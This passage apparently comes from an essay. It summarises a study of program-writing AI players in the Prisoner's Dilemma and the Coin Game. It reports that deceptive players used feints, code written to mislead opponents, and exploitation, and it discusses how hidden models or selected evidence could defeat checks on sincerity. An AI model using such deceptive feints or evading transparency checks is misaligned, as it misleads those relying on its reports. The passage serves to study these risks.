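The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other players did, and only they made much use of feints, programs written mainly to mislead the reader. They did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative players lost only a moderate amount to exploitation and often rewrote their programs to defend against what they had read. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, when the players could rely on earlier rounds.

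Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types of player became more common. In the Coin Game, the players that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The players could read each other's programs, which allowed cooperation to last but did not guarantee it.

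A could use short, readable programs like these to check B's sincerity. If B let such a program decide which offers to accept, with the forecast as one of its inputs, A could read how B would act on the forecast. But the forecast itself might still come from a large model that A couldn't read, working on evidence that B had selected. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that they assumed perfect transparency. Their software ran the same programs that the players saw, so players didn't have to worry about fakes. The players also had no hidden strength to prove.
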